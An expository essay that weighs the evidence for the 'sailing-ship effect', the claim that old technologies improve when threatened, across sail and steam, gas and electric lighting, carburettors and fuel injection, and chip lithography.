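Builders might not have improved any sailing ships in response to steam, even if steam did lead sail after 1865 and sailing ships grew faster after steamships did. A fleet of 50 ships of 200 tons and 50 of 800 tons has an average size of 500 tons. If owners scrap 25 of the small ships, the average rises by 20%, to 600 tons, with no new ships.

Steam took the short routes first, and small sailing ships probably did much of their work there. A good year for steam could well have pushed small ships out of the sailing fleet and so raised its average size. That would produce the pattern Damásio and Mendonça were looking for, with steam leading and sail following.

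A common cause could also make growth in steamships come before growth in sailing ships. Damásio and Mendonça note that new hull materials and ways of building frames enlarged both types of ship. The pattern would appear if builders used iron and steel for large steamers first and for large sailing ships a few years later. Sailing ships would then have gained from a spillover (an idea or part developed for one technology that improves its rival), but not necessarily because steam threatened them.

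Size is also an imperfect measure of cost, which mattered most to shipowners. The huge steel sailing ships of around 1900 carried a lot of cargo, but they were hard to manoeuvre and difficult to protect in storms. A ship that carries twice as much is a poor investment if it takes twice as long to load or spends months waiting for a full cargo.

*Engineering Analysis of 19th Century British Merchant Ships* (Cannon, 2019) avoided the problem of fleet averages by studying individual designs. Cannon made digital models of 61 British ships from plans and builders' wooden half-models, then calculated how fast each would sail in given winds. Better hull shapes accounted for most of the gains. Clippers were a fast type of ship that became fashionable in the 1850s. The average windjammer, a large sailing cargo ship of the late nineteenth century, could carry more than a clipper and sailed better against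 the wind.

The designs of late sailing ships did improve, so scrapping cannot explain all of the increase in size. Cannon's results also fit a retreat to bulk cargo. Once steamships had taken the customers who would pay for speed, owners of sailing ships had more reason to order ships that carried large cargoes cheaply.

### Speed as a second measure

Speed is a useful check because it depends less directly on the age and size of the fleet. Hatton studied 311 direct voyages by emigrant sailing ships from Britain to Adelaide between 1848 and 1885. Over that period the journey became 25 days shorter. Larger ships and iron ships were faster, and clipper design alone shortened the journey by about eight days.

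Several of the causes Hatton gives for shorter voyages had little to do with steam. Port charges once depended only on a ship's length and breadth, which encouraged owners to order deep, narrow, flat-bottomed ships. Britain revised the rule in 1836 and made the new one compulsory in 1855. The Australian gold rush of the early 1850s drew fast ships to the route and gave builders a reason to launch more.

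Captains also changed their routes. From 1848 John Towson, an examiner of ships' officers in Liverpool, published tables that helped them follow the "great circle" route, the shortest path over the Earth's surface. This route took ships far south into strong westerly winds. Better ships and better routes reinforced each other. Hatton examined the tracks of 290 voyages to Melbourne between 1854 and 1862 and found that clippers were both faster on a given course and better able to use the southern route.

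Cannon's models suggest that any effect of the tonnage rules was smaller and more gradual than historians had thought. British ships had also been improving before 1849, when Parliament repealed the Navigation Acts, which had protected British shipping from foreign competition. But a long, steady improvement in hull design is no easier to attribute to steam than an improvement caused by a sudden change in the law would be.

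Sailing ships on the route from Britain to Sydney gained speed more slowly as steam became a stronger rival, the opposite of what we would expect if steam was driving the improvement. Hatton also reports that the average emigrant voyage on this route fell from 125 days in 1837–41 to 101 days in 1857–61, and to 87 days in 1877–81. Journey times fell by 19% in the first 20 years, when steamers could hardly compete over such a distance, and by 14% in the next 20, when steam engines were improving rapidly.

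Progress slowed, which is the opposite of what the sailing-ship effect predicts. The comparison is imperfect because ships probably saved some of the early time by no longer stopping at the Cape of Good Hope, and each further day may have been harder to save. Still, the figures give no evidence that the threat from steam made voyage times under sail fall faster.

Sail's gains in speed were also small compared with steam's advantage. *From Sail to Steam* (Galofré-Vilà, Bogart and Álvarez-Palau, 2025) uses records of nearly 70,000 voyages to Barcelona between 1795 and 1915. The average speed of arriving ships rose from about 2 knots to 7.5 during the nineteenth century, mostly because steamships replaced sailing ships. The researchers found that steam cut travel time by 70% when they compared voyages from the same port and allowed for the month, the year and the captain's surname.

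That figure might be too high if owners sent steamers to the places where speed was most profitable. To correct for this, Galofré-Vilà and colleagues used the fact that better engines opened longer and longer routes to steam, regardless of the demand for speed on each route. The estimate fell to 61%. By these two estimates, a sailing ship took roughly two and a half to three and a third times as long as a steamer, while 40 years of improvements to sailing ships had cut the time of the voyage to Sydney by only 30%.

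The routes differ, and Barcelona received many ships from nearby Mediterranean ports, where steam could compete early. But sailing ships had little chance of catching up for customers who wanted speed. Only improvements that made cargo cheaper to carry could have kept steam out, and neither tonnage nor speed measures that cost directly. Kelly and Ó Gráda found that larger ships were no faster in the period they studied, so the two proxies do not reliably rise together.

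### Did better sailing ships delay steam?

Better sailing ships could have delayed the adoption of steamships whether or not competition from steam had prompted the improvements. Sailing-ship builders might also have improved their ships greatly in response to steam without changing any owner's decision to buy a steamer.

None of the tests above measures the delay, and the delay in Filatrella and De Liso's model is simulated. A historical estimate would have to compare, for each route and year, the cost of carrying cargo by steam with the cost of carrying it in sailing ships of, say, 1840s design.

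The growth of steam's range allows a rough estimate of how long the delay could have been. Suppose that better sailing ships shortened the distance at which steam could compete by 1,000 nautical miles. Steam's range grew by about 150 nautical miles a year, so steamers would have reached each affected route six or seven years later. The 1,000 miles is only an illustration, and the delay would scale in proportion to it. The delay would apply only to routes that steam had not yet taken when sailing ships improved.

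Graham's argument suggests that improvements to sail delayed steam only briefly compared with how long sail survived. Early steamers needed so much fuel on the voyage to Australia that owners had good reason to choose even an old-fashioned sailing ship. Improvements to sail would have mattered most later, when more efficient engines had made steam and sail cost about the same.

The colliers complicate the answer further, because sailing ships carried coal for steamships as well as competing with them. A larger or cheaper sailing ship could deliver coal to a distant port at a lower price, which reduced the cost of running a steamer from there. The same improvement could therefore delay steam on one route, by making sailing ships cheaper for ordinary cargo, and hasten it on another, by making coal cheaper.

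## Gas lighting and electric lighting

Electric light became a serious rival to gas in the late 1870s. By then gas companies had been lighting British streets for about seventy years. They made gas from coal and piped it to street lamps, shops and houses. When Thomas Edison announced a new light bulb in 1878, gas shares plunged in both Britain and the United States, although they soon recovered. Gas companies had more options than the owners of sailing ships. They could cut their prices, make gas light brighter, or sell gas for purposes other than lighting.

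Two kinds of electric light competed with gas. In an arc lamp, current jumped a small gap between two carbon rods and produced a light of 1,500 to 6,000 candlepower, too strong for most rooms but well suited to a main street. In Edison's incandescent bulb, current heated a thin filament until it glowed. These bulbs gave 10 to 20 candlepower, about as much as an ordinary gas light, but did not foul the air.

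### Price

The quickest response available to gas companies was to cut prices. Shiman (1993), in *Explaining the Collapse of the British Electrical Supply Industry in the 1880s*, compared British and American gas and electric prices. The average price of American gas fell from $3.15 per thousand cubic feet in 1878 to $1.77 in 1886 and $1.42 in 1890. The gas industry seems to have cut its prices to keep out electric lighting.

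New York's records suggest that electric lighting did not push the city's gas companies to cut their prices. In 1879, the year after Edison announced his work on electric lighting, the companies secretly agreed to raise the price to $2.25 per thousand cubic feet, and they kept it there until late 1884. In 1883 the seven main companies took in $2.17 per thousand cubic feet and spent about $1.18, for a profit of about 99 cents. The price then fell to $1.75 because a new gas company had entered the market, and to $1.50 in 1885 because the state legislature passed a law to lower it.

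Gas companies could have cut prices but had little reason to. Early electric stations were small and served only a few districts, so a gas company that charged the same price everywhere would have had to cut it for all its customers to keep a few. Even in street lighting, where competition was fiercest, New York's gas companies bid almost the same high prices throughout the 1880s. By 1885 they had lost only about 10% of that business to Brush, the leading arc-lighting company. Brush took the downtown streets, while the gas companies kept the outlying ones, where a few very bright lamps were less useful.

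Lower gas prices might not have kept gas lamps on downtown streets. Shiman estimates that in the mid-1880s an arc lamp cost a typical large American city about 5 cents an hour and replaced about five gas lamps, or 1 cent an hour for each gas lamp replaced. A gas lamp burned five cubic feet an hour, which cost 0.75 cents at $1.50 per thousand cubic feet. The city paid a third more for arc lighting and got about ten times as much light. If New York's companies had sold gas at cost, arc lighting would have cost about 70% more than gas. But New York was already paying more than three times the price of gas lighting on its arc-lit streets, so a cut of that size would probably have made little difference there.

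### Why Britain lagged

In 1890 the United States had 235,000 arc lights in use, while Britain had only 700 on its streets. These figures exaggerate the gap, because the American figure is not limited to street lights and many British factories, shops and offices had arc lights too. But the gap in public electricity supply was also very large. The United States had almost 2,000 central power stations in 1891, while Britain had 25 by one count in 1889.

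Many historians blame cheap gas for the slow spread of electric lighting in Britain. British gas averaged 64 cents per thousand cubic feet in 1883, and London's largest gas company charged 79 cents. At the London price, a gas lamp cost about 0.4 cents an hour. Coal and labour were cheaper in Britain, so Shiman estimates that British firms should have been able to offer arc light at about 4.3 cents an hour, or 0.86 cents for each gas lamp replaced. A London district would then have paid a little over twice as much for electric light as for gas. The authorities in Chelsea did receive an electric bid that was double their gas bill.

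Shiman concludes that price was only part of the explanation, because American cities willingly paid extra for a better light and British cities almost never did. British officials looked closely at costs, and one London authority invited electric bids to force down the price of gas. Taste may also have played a part. Nye (2019), in *The Artificial Lighting Available to European and American Museums, 1800–1915*, reports that Americans were generally enthusiastic about the white light of arc lamps, while many Europeans preferred the yellow light of gas.

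However, most American cities paid a premium of only 5% to 40%, well below the doubling that Chelsea faced. New York accepted an even larger increase, but it was an exception. Price may therefore explain more of the British lag than Shiman allows.

Low gas prices probably did delay electric light in Britain, but they came from an old policy, not from gas companies adapting to the threat of electricity. Britain had regulated its gas companies since the 1850s, and under its "sliding scale" a company could pay its shareholders a higher dividend only if it lowered its price. Hannah's *The Global Supply of Lighting in 1900* finds a similar pattern across cities, with electric lighting most common where incompetent regulation of gas had made electricity profitable.

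The main rival explanation is the Electric Lighting Act of 1882, which set the rules for public electricity supply. It allowed a local authority to buy out a private supply company after 21 years, so investors risked losing the business just as it became profitable. Parliament extended the period to 42 years in 1888. Bright (1949) says in *The Electric-Lamp Industry* that the Act's restrictive terms held the British industry back somewhat until then.

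The pattern of adoption gives this explanation some support. The Act applied to companies that supplied the public, but a factory could still run its own generator. Arc lights spread in factories and shops, even though they could buy the same cheap gas as everyone else, while public supply stalled. The comparison is imperfect because some factories had spare steam power and could make electricity more cheaply than a supply company.

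The timing suggests that price held electric lighting back more than the Act did. Many British cities tested electric street lighting in 1882, when the Act had had little time to affect them, and went back to gas as soon as the tests ended because gas was cheaper. Electric light also didn't spread quickly among households after Parliament relaxed the terms. The Open University's *It's 1892, and the future's bright for gas lighting* (2017) reprints a newspaper report of a shareholders' meeting of London's Gas Light and Coke Company. The chairman said that 2,600 people in the company's area used electric light, equal to less than 1.25% of its customers.

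The chairman believed that the streets around Bond Street had more electric lighting than anywhere else in the world, yet the company's gas revenue there had fallen by only about 5% between 1889 and 1891. Its revenue over the whole area had grown by £92,000 in the last year alone. The chairman wanted to reassure shareholders, and a rise in the price of gas probably accounted for some of that growth. But the number of electric users suggests that the Act did not keep most Londoners on gas. It probably did more to discourage investors from building power stations in the 1880s.

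### Brighter gas

Gas companies also tried to compete on quality. In the United States they adopted "water gas", which brightened an ordinary light from 16 candlepower to between 21 and 25. British manufacturers brought out much larger street lamps, including one of 500 candlepower. The industry also began to advertise. According to Hide's *Profession versus Trade*, worry about electricity led gas engineers to organise half of an exhibition of gas and electric appliances at London's Crystal Palace in 1882–83. This was the gas companies' first combined effort to promote their product.

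The big lamps worked, but they used a lot of gas. London tested them in place of the electric lights it had rejected, but they cost three to four times as much as the old gas lamps, and the city rejected them too. A traveller arriving from New York in 1884 complained of "the dull and dark streets of London". This supports the view that cost was the main obstacle in Britain, since the city turned down expensive bright lights of both kinds.

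Electric light may have helped the gas companies at first. Shiman cites reports that gas sales rose after electric lighting arrived, because people used to bright streets wanted brighter rooms and burned more gas to get them. The reports are plausible, but sales would probably have risen anyway, since cities were growing and American gas was getting cheaper. If electric street lighting did create this demand, gas could meet it for some years before most households could afford electricity.

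### The Welsbach mantle

The gas industry's breakthrough was the incandescent mantle, which the Austrian chemist Carl Auer von Welsbach patented in 1885. An ordinary gas flame shines because specks of carbon glow in it before they burn, and most of the energy in the gas becomes heat. A Bunsen burner mixes the gas with air first, so the carbon burns completely and the flame is much hotter but almost colourless.

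The mantle is a solid mesh that glows in this hot flame. To make one, Auer soaked cotton fabric in salts of metals such as thorium and cerium, then burned the cotton away, leaving a fragile mesh of metal oxides. These oxides glow brightly when heated and give off relatively little infrared radiation, so more of the energy comes out as visible light.

Matthews (1981), in *The London Gasworks*, gives approximate figures for the light that different burners produced from the same amount of gas.

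| Burner | Candlepower per cubic foot of gas per hour |
|---|---|
| Flat flame | 2–2.5 |
| Argand (a ring of small jets) | 3 |
| Regenerative (heats the air before it reaches the flame) | 7 |
| Early mantle | 10 |
| Inverted mantle | 20 |
| High-pressure mantle | 60 |

Regenerative burners were practical only for large lights, and even well-off households in the 1880s mostly used flat flames. The early mantle gave four to five times as much light as a flat flame from the same amount of gas, so these households could have much brighter rooms or much smaller gas bills.

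The first mantles broke at the slightest draught, and the British company that sold them failed. Auer then changed the mixture of oxides to make the mantles stronger. The reorganised company had sold 20,000 mantles by 1893 and 600,000 by 1896. Nye reports that more than ten million mantle burners were in use in the United States by 1900.

### Was the mantle a response to electricity?

Nye attributes the mantle to competition from arc lights. Gould likewise says in *Manufactured and Natural Gas* (1946) that American manufacturers began making mantles to compete with electric power stations. If so, the mantle is an excellent example of the sailing-ship effect.

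*The Work of Dr. Carl Auer von Welsbach* (Barrows, 1909) summarises a 1901 lecture in which the inventor gave a different account. Around 1880 Auer was a student at Heidelberg, studying a group of metals called the rare earths. He wanted to examine the light that one of their oxides gave off when heated, but the small beads he was using glowed too faintly. He soaked a piece of cotton in the salts and burned the cotton away, and was surprised that the oxide kept the shape of the cloth. He did not think of lighting as a use until another oxide glowed much more strongly.

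Auer's account fits his training, although he gave it some twenty years later and, as a scientist, may have preferred a story of pure curiosity to one about a commercial race. His teacher at Heidelberg was Robert Bunsen, whose burner made the mantle possible, and Auer was already working on rare earths. He also did not work for a gas company trying to beat Edison.

There is little reason to think that Auer took the idea for the mantle from electric lighting. Edison's bulb also works by heating a solid until it glows, but gas inventors had been trying to do this long before Edison. Theatres used limelight, in which a gas flame heats a piece of lime, and an inventor named Frankenstein made a coated mantle in 1849. The French inventor Clamond patented another in 1882. Barrows thinks that Auer probably knew only as much about the earlier lamps as any well-read chemist would have.

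The discovery therefore looks mostly like a coincidence, but electricity probably had more influence on the mantle's later development. Barrows reports that sales fell once the novelty wore off, because the mantle was not enough better than other lights to make up for the breakages. Auer responded to the slump by looking for a better mixture. Gas companies also had a new reason to welcome a device that let customers burn less gas, because those customers might otherwise switch to electricity. The invention does not meet the strict definition of the sailing-ship effect, which requires intent, but its later improvement and promotion may.

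### How the mantle improved the light bulb

Improvement in gas lighting also affected electric lighting. Bright writes that makers of electric bulbs, protected by Edison's patents, did little to improve the basic design between the mid-1880s and 1893. They tried much harder from 1894 onwards, and he calls competition from gas and arc lights a powerful stimulus to progress until about 1910.

Part of this was a change in how manufacturers designed existing bulbs. A carbon filament gives more light per unit of electricity if it runs hotter, but it also burns out sooner. The standard bulb had lasted about 1,000 hours. After the mantle appeared, more customers bought efficient bulbs that lasted 800 hours, and when better mantles came out, manufacturers introduced bulbs that lasted only 600 hours.

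Edison's basic patents expired around the time the gas mantle became popular, and their expiry alone would have increased competition among bulb makers. Bright thinks both the expiry and the mantle mattered. The move to shorter-lived bulbs is the clearest sign of the mantle's influence, because it followed successive improvements in gas lighting. In the simple model of delay, the mantle raised the value of gas lighting, but it also seems to have made electric lighting improve faster, which would have shortened the delay.

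Metal filaments enabled electric lighting to prevail over gas early in the twentieth century. The National Inventors Hall of Fame's *Carl Auer von Welsbach* credits Auer, the chemist who did most to prolong gas lighting, with inventing the metal-filament bulb as well as the gas mantle.

### Cooking and heating

The gas industry's most lasting response was to sell gas for cooking and heating. Electricity seems only to have hastened a move already under way, although National Grid's *Competition from Electricity 1870* says that it forced the industry into these markets. Matthews found that the gas company in Maidstone began hiring out cookers in 1857, and a London company followed in 1867. Daytime use, mostly for purposes other than lighting, rose from probably less than 10% of London gas sales in 1860 to 31% in 1886, when hardly any London homes had electric light.

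The largest growth came later. The South Metropolitan company, which served south London, began hiring out cookers in 1878, the year of Edison's announcement. It had 10,000 on hire in 1889, enough for about 13% of its customers, and 120,000 in 1900, enough for 63%. By 1914 London's three gas companies had more than a million cookers on hire.

Matthews attributes the spread of gas to working-class homes to rising living standards, cheaper gas, the mantle and the coin meter, which let people pay for gas a penny at a time. *Governing transitions* (Arapostathis, Carlsson-Hyslop and colleagues, 2013) also describes the move into cooking and poorer homes as led by the market. Between 1887 and 1914, the number of gas customers in London more than quadrupled, while the gas supply rose by only 65%. The new customers were poorer, and mantles needed less gas.

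This growth could have affected electric lighting in two opposite ways. A family that had gas pipes for its cooker could light its rooms with a cheap mantle and put off paying for electric wiring. But a company that earned money from cookers had less reason to fight for the lighting trade. In the United States, the gas industry's output grew by 6.4% a year between 1899 and 1929, even as gas lighting declined. Gould reports that more than five million gas stoves and heaters were in use by 1914, and that lighting was a negligible use of gas after 1919.

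### How long the delay lasted

Competition between gas and electric lighting ended at different times in homes and on streets. In 1900, Boston and New York had more than four times as much electric lighting per person as London. In 1906, 80% of the South Metropolitan gas company's private customers used gas mantles. In 1911, manufacturers introduced bulbs with a strong drawn-tungsten filament, and by 1915, according to Nye, electric bulbs had proved the best form of lighting.

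The mantle therefore kept gas competitive in homes for about 18 years, from its commercial success in 1893 to the arrival of drawn tungsten in 1911. Gas might have stayed competitive longer without better filaments. Carbon bulbs roughly doubled the light they gave per unit of electricity between 1880 and 1896, an average gain of 4.7% a year. At that pace, bulbs would have needed 30 to 35 years to match the mantle's four- to fivefold gain. This estimate is rough because it leaves out changes in the prices of gas, electricity and bulbs.

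The gas mantle probably delayed electric light in most homes by no more than about eighteen years. It could delay electric light only in households that would otherwise have chosen electricity. Very few Londoners had electric light in 1892, before mantles sold in large numbers, so most of those who bought a mantle in the 1890s would otherwise have kept an older gas burner, an oil lamp or candles.

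Kerosene was also an incumbent. Kerosene lamps provided about a fifth of Britain's artificial light around 1900, according to Our World in Data (2025). Hannah describes them as the most important modern source of light that year and says they were used most widely in the United States. Only about 20% of American homes had electric lighting in 1920, according to Nye, although gas lighting had nearly disappeared by then. Many of the other homes presumably still used kerosene. Better gas lamps cannot explain why these homes got electricity late, especially where there was no gas supply.

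Gas lighting lasted longest in British streets. Matthews says the mantle allowed gas companies to hold out against electricity in street lighting until the 1930s. William Sugg & Co's *The End of Street Lighting by Gas in the UK* reports that Britain still had 673,133 gas street lamps in 1950 and 529,876 in 1956, when they were disappearing at about 7% a year. The firm, which made such lamps, estimates that the mantle and high-pressure gas together probably prolonged gas lighting by 50 years. That estimate describes how long the last users kept gas. Electric light had become the usual choice for new installations well before they gave it up.

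## Why old technologies improve, and how much delay results

The makers of an old technology may have little to do with its improvement after a rival appears. The average size of sailing ships could grow because owners scrapped the small ones, and the gas mantle began as a chemist's chance discovery. Pearson summarises three explanations for late improvement that the business scholar Daniel Snow set out in a 2004 study of the carburettor. The first is greater effort by the threatened firms. The second is sorting, in which the old technology appears to improve because people first stop using it for the purposes it suits least. The third is spillovers of parts or ideas from the new technology to the old.

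Greater effort and spillovers can both delay the new product because they give buyers a better old one. Sorting doesn't give any buyer a better product, so it causes no delay by itself, even if the old technology's figures look impressive.

### Greater effort

Nathan Rosenberg argued in 1976 that the threat of a new technology often does more to make an industry efficient than ordinary competition among its firms does. He admitted that nobody knows what the sailing ships of the 1880s would have been like without steam and called his view of that case "a reasonable conjecture".

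One objection, which Pearson credits to Howells, is that firms in a competitive market should have no easy improvements left to make. A shipbuilder who knew how to build a cheaper sailing ship could have taken customers from competitors long before steam arrived. A threatened firm can also leave the business or switch to the new technology, and either may be wiser than spending more on the old one.

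Snow answered that greater effort is plausible only if weak competition had let firms leave some improvements undone, and if leaving or switching is expensive.

Carmakers meet the second condition. *The legend about sailing ship effects* (Sick, Nienaber and colleagues, 2016) describes how petrol cars became cheaper or more useful as more people bought them. Large factories spread their fixed costs over more cars, fuel stations and repair shops multiplied, and drivers got used to the technology. A carmaker that switches to electric motors gives up much of this advantage, so it can be rational to keep improving the petrol engine even if electric cars would eventually be better.

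Improving an old technology can be profitable even when a firm expects a new one to replace it. Suppose a factory earns $20 million a year and will have to close in four years. An improvement that costs $15 million and keeps the factory open for a fifth year is worth making, provided that interest doesn't use up the gain. But such an improvement delays the closure by only a year, and the firm will stop making more of them once they cost more than the extra sales bring in.

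### Sorting

Suppose an industry sells equal numbers of three cars, all with carburettors. The luxury car does 15 miles per gallon, the family car 22 and the small car 32. Fuel injection then replaces the carburettor, first in the luxury car and later in the family car. To isolate the effect of sorting, suppose also that injection changes no car's fuel economy.

| Stage | Cars with carburettors | Average miles per gallon | Cars with fuel injection | Average miles per gallon |
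|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before injection | Luxury, family, small | 23 | None | – |
| Luxury car switches | Family, small | 27 | Luxury | 15 |
| Family car switches | Small | 32 | Luxury, family | 18.5 |

The average for carburetted cars rises by 39%, although every car uses as much fuel as before. The average for injected cars also rises in the last step. Carburettors also appear much more economical than fuel injection, although the only real difference is which cars use them.

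Sorting and real improvement can happen together. If the family car and the small car had each become 5% more economical by the time the luxury car switched, the average for carburetted cars would have risen from 23 to 28.35 miles per gallon. Sorting would account for 4 of the 5.35 gained, or about three quarters. Researchers can separate the two by following the same models from year to year, or by calculating what the average would have been if the mix of cars had stayed the same.

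Profits can mislead in the same way. The management scholar Rita McGrath gives the example of America's integrated steel mills, which make steel from ore. As smaller "mini-mills" took over the cheap end of the market, the integrated mills' results improved because the steel they still sold had higher margins. A manager looking only at margins would have seen a recovery, even though the mills were losing customers. The whole industry later went through a massive restructuring.

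Sorting can still lead to real improvement. McGrath, summarizing a 2008 article by Snow, explains that a firm that serves fewer markets can concentrate on them and learn more about what they need. The old technology then becomes harder to displace in those markets, but this does not slow its rival in the markets it has abandoned.

### Spillovers

Carburettors of the 1980s show how an old product can take on new parts. A basic carburettor mixes fuel and air mechanically, without measuring the result. EngineLabs' *K&N's Electronic Carburetor Injection Offers New-School Reliability* describes how General Motors added electronic feedback to its Quadrajet carburettor. An oxygen sensor monitored the air-fuel ratio. If the engine was getting too much or too little fuel, the system changed the length of the electrical pulses to a solenoid, a small electromagnetic device that adjusted the flow.

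Snow counts an improvement to an old technology as a spillover only if the rival technology's arrival was necessary for it. The carburettor's electronics may not fully meet this test, because tighter limits on exhaust emissions gave carmakers a reason to control the fuel-air mixture more precisely even without competition from fuel injection.

Whether a spillover delays the new technology also depends on what the firm learns from it. Furr and Snow (2015), in *Intergenerational Hybrids*, studied the population of American carburettor makers. Those that built hybrids of carburettors and fuel injection gained knowledge that improved their carburettors. Firms that made better hybrids also made better fuel-injection products later. Building hybrids may have taught them something useful, although firms with good engineers would probably have made both well anyway.

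A firm may introduce a hybrid to prolong the old technology or to ease its own move to the new one. *Blocking and Bridging*, a study of when hybrids hinder or help a transition, finds that introducing the hybrid early is essential for both purposes, so one cannot tell from the timing which purpose the firm has. The question of purpose also arises when software companies add AI models to existing products.

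### The carburettor's last gasp

By the late 1970s the carburettor seemed near its limit. Engineers were struggling to improve fuel economy and to make carburettors work with the equipment that emissions rules required. In 1980 carmakers first offered electronic fuel injection on mass-produced cars in the United States. It controlled the mixture of air and fuel more accurately, which improved fuel economy and allowed better emissions equipment.

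The change from carburettors to fuel injection still took about ten years. Early injection systems cost $600 more than carburettors and were less reliable, so carmakers fitted them only to luxury and performance cars. Even in the early 1980s, observers were unsure that injection would replace carburettors. Meanwhile, the fuel economy of carburetted cars rose sharply.

Snow used patent records and two sets of vehicle data from the US Environmental Protection Agency to find out why. According to Pearson, all three explanations played some part, but the evidence was stronger for some than for others.

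As carmakers adopted fuel injection, an important part of the rise in carburetted cars' average fuel economy came from changes in which cars still used carburettors, rather than from better carburettors. This fits with luxury and performance cars, which tend to use a lot of fuel, having switched first.

Spillovers also explained a substantial part of the gain. Carburetted cars with electronic feedback systems improved faster than those without them. Snow also looked for evidence of greater effort by checking whether the firms most committed to carburettors had worked hardest to improve them, but the results were ambiguous.

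That test may have missed some of the effort because it compares firms that depended heavily on carburettors with firms that depended on them less. If every carburettor maker had doubled its research budget in 1981, for example, the comparison would not detect the increase.

Fuel economy is also an indirect measure of a carburettor's quality. In the early 1980s American fuel-economy standards were rising quickly and petrol was expensive, so carmakers had good reasons to save fuel in every way they could. They made cars lighter, for example, and a car that weighs 10% less goes about 4% further on a gallon. Some of the carburettor's apparent last gasp probably came from changes to the rest of the car.

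Snow's later work with the management scholar Nathan Furr gives more weight to deliberate action by firms. *Threat Rigidity or Threat Action?* (Furr and Snow, 2012) covered the whole carburettor industry over twenty years and found support for the idea that firms' efforts to "innovate, reallocate, and recombine" had produced the late burst of performance. *Technology Counteroffensive Strategies* reports that such responses also improved the products and helped many of the firms survive.

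These findings seem to conflict with the 2008 article, in which, by McGrath's account, Snow rejected the usual story that managers urgently invest in the old technology. Part of the conflict is about what counts as effort. Firms choose to move carburettors to the cars that suit them best, but in the data this looks like sorting. Adding electronics to a carburettor also takes engineering work, even though it counts as a spillover. The later studies therefore suggest that firms drove some of the sorting and borrowing, but they don't show that the carburettor improved mainly because its makers refined the old design.

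A small improvement in carburettors could make fuel injection much less worthwhile to a buyer. Suppose a car covers 12,000 miles a year at 20 miles per gallon and petrol costs $1.25 a gallon. Fuel injection that raises fuel economy to 22 miles per gallon costs an extra $600 and saves about $68 a year, so it takes nearly nine years to pay for itself. If a better carburettor reaches 21 miles per gallon, a 5% improvement, injection saves only about $32 a year and takes more than 18 years to pay for itself.

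This effect shrinks as the new technology gets cheaper. If the extra cost of injection falls from $600 to $100, the same carburettor improvement lengthens the payback period from about a year and a half to three years, and many buyers would accept either. That may be why a dramatic improvement in carburetted cars led to a delay of only about a year, according to INSEAD's summary.

### Fighting on or retreating

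Adner and Snow contrast racing, in which a firm improves the old technology to try to keep its existing market, with retreat, in which it turns to customers who still have a reason to prefer that technology.

An old technology can retreat because customers differ in ways that were hard to see before its rival arrived. When every pen was a fountain pen, people who liked how it wrote and people who just needed a pen bought the same thing, until the ballpoint separated them. MIT Sloan Management Review's *A new look at older technologies* uses fountain pens as one example of an old technology surviving this way. It also mentions a maker of chip-printing equipment, studied by Adner and Snow, that had tight resources after a restructuring and decided not to compete in the next generation of the technology.

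Adner and Snow think such a choice can be rational and does not necessarily mean that managers have failed. A company without the money or skills to make the new product may earn more from a small, loyal market than from an expensive attempt to catch up. They add in *Bold Retreat* that many firms that redouble their efforts to upgrade an old technology succeed. But an old technology can improve and still be replaced, as the carburettor was in new cars.

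Racing and retreating cause different kinds of delay. In a hypothetical market of 1,000 customers, 100 have a strong reason to prefer the old product. If racing keeps the other 900 for one extra year, it delays adoption by 900 customer-years and the new technology's dominance by a year. If retreat keeps the 100 for twenty years, it delays adoption by 2,000 customer-years but barely changes the date of dominance. Measuring time to dominance will therefore miss most of the effect of retreat, and studying the last remaining users will overstate how long the old technology held back its rival.

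Retreating from the main market can even bring forward the date when the new technology takes over, as with Kodak's discontinued films. The retreating firm stops cutting prices in that market, and it may sell the factories and dismiss the engineers it would need to return. Its sales figures and average margins may then look healthier than those of a firm that is still competing there.

### Ten generations of chip-making equipment

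Carburettors are only one case, but *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution* (Adner and Kapoor, 2016) compares ten transitions in one industry, which makes it possible to ask how much longer a transition takes when the old technology has room to improve. The study covers lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon chips, from 1972 to 2009. Its evidence includes sales data from the research firm VLSI Research and information from people in the industry.

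In each transition the new machines promised better performance than the old ones, yet some generations took over quickly, others took many years and some never replaced the old technology. Chipmakers knew the new machines were available and were eager for higher performance, so ignorance and indifference, two common explanations for slow diffusion, are unlikely to account for these differences.

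#### How an old machine gets better

A lithography machine shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the circuit pattern. A lens projects the pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive material, the resist. The size of the smallest feature that the machine can print, called its resolution, is

resolution = k1 × wavelength / lens aperture

A smaller result lets chipmakers fit more circuits on a chip. The lens aperture, or numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can collect. The factor k1 covers the rest of the process, including the mask, the resist and the skill of the engineers.

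A new generation usually used light of a shorter wavelength. G-line machines used light of 436 nanometres (billionths of a metre), and I-line machines used 365. If k1 is 0.8 and the aperture is 0.30 in both machines, the G-line machine prints features of 1,163 nanometres and the I-line machine prints features of 973. But increasing the G-line machine's aperture by 20%, to 0.36, reduces its features to 969 nanometres, which cancels the advantage of the new wavelength.

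DUV 248, which used 248-nanometre deep ultraviolet light, had a larger lead. An I-line machine could match its resolution only by improving aperture and k1 by a combined 47%, for instance with a 25% larger aperture and a 15% lower k1. This is harder but possible, because the two gains multiply. The aperture can only widen so far, because a wider one reduces the depth of focus and so requires a flatter wafer.

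A factory usually has to buy another machine to get a better lens, but better masks and resists can also improve the machines it already owns. They therefore strengthen the old technology where the cost of switching is highest.

Much of the progress therefore came from companies that did not make the machines. Adner and Kapoor build on a 1995 study by the economist Rebecca Henderson, who found that better components, complementary products and users' skills had extended the life of optical lithography. They mention a similar pattern in aircraft piston engines, which benefited from General Electric's components and Royal Dutch Shell's fuels and lubricants between 1910 and 1945.

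#### Obstacles to the new machine

The same dependence on other products can hold back a new technology. Adner and Kapoor distinguish how well a product performs as developed from how well it performs in use. An electric car may have an excellent battery and motor, but it is much less useful if its driver cannot find a charging station.

A DUV 248 machine likewise needed more than a good lens. It also needed a suitable light source, typically a laser instead of the mercury lamps that produced G-line and I-line light, and a resist that worked at the new wavelength. Until suppliers could provide both reliably, the machine could not achieve the resolution the formula predicted.

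Adner and Kapoor classified each transition by whether the new technology faced serious obstacles of this sort and whether the old one had much room to improve. They expected the new technology to take over fastest when neither was true and slowest when both were.

#### How long the transitions took

New generations took an average of three years to become dominant when the old generation had little room to improve and the new one faced few obstacles. I-line took seven years, with few obstacles of its own but an improving rival. DUV 248 had both an improving rival and obstacles of its own, and it took eleven years.

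The difference between three and seven years is a rough estimate of how much delay an improving incumbent can add. In the simple model of delay, it means that the old technology improved 57% as fast as the new one, assuming the same starting gap and switching costs. The equivalent figure for the carburettor was 20%. Both figures are plausible, but the relative rate of improvement depends heavily on which technologies are competing.

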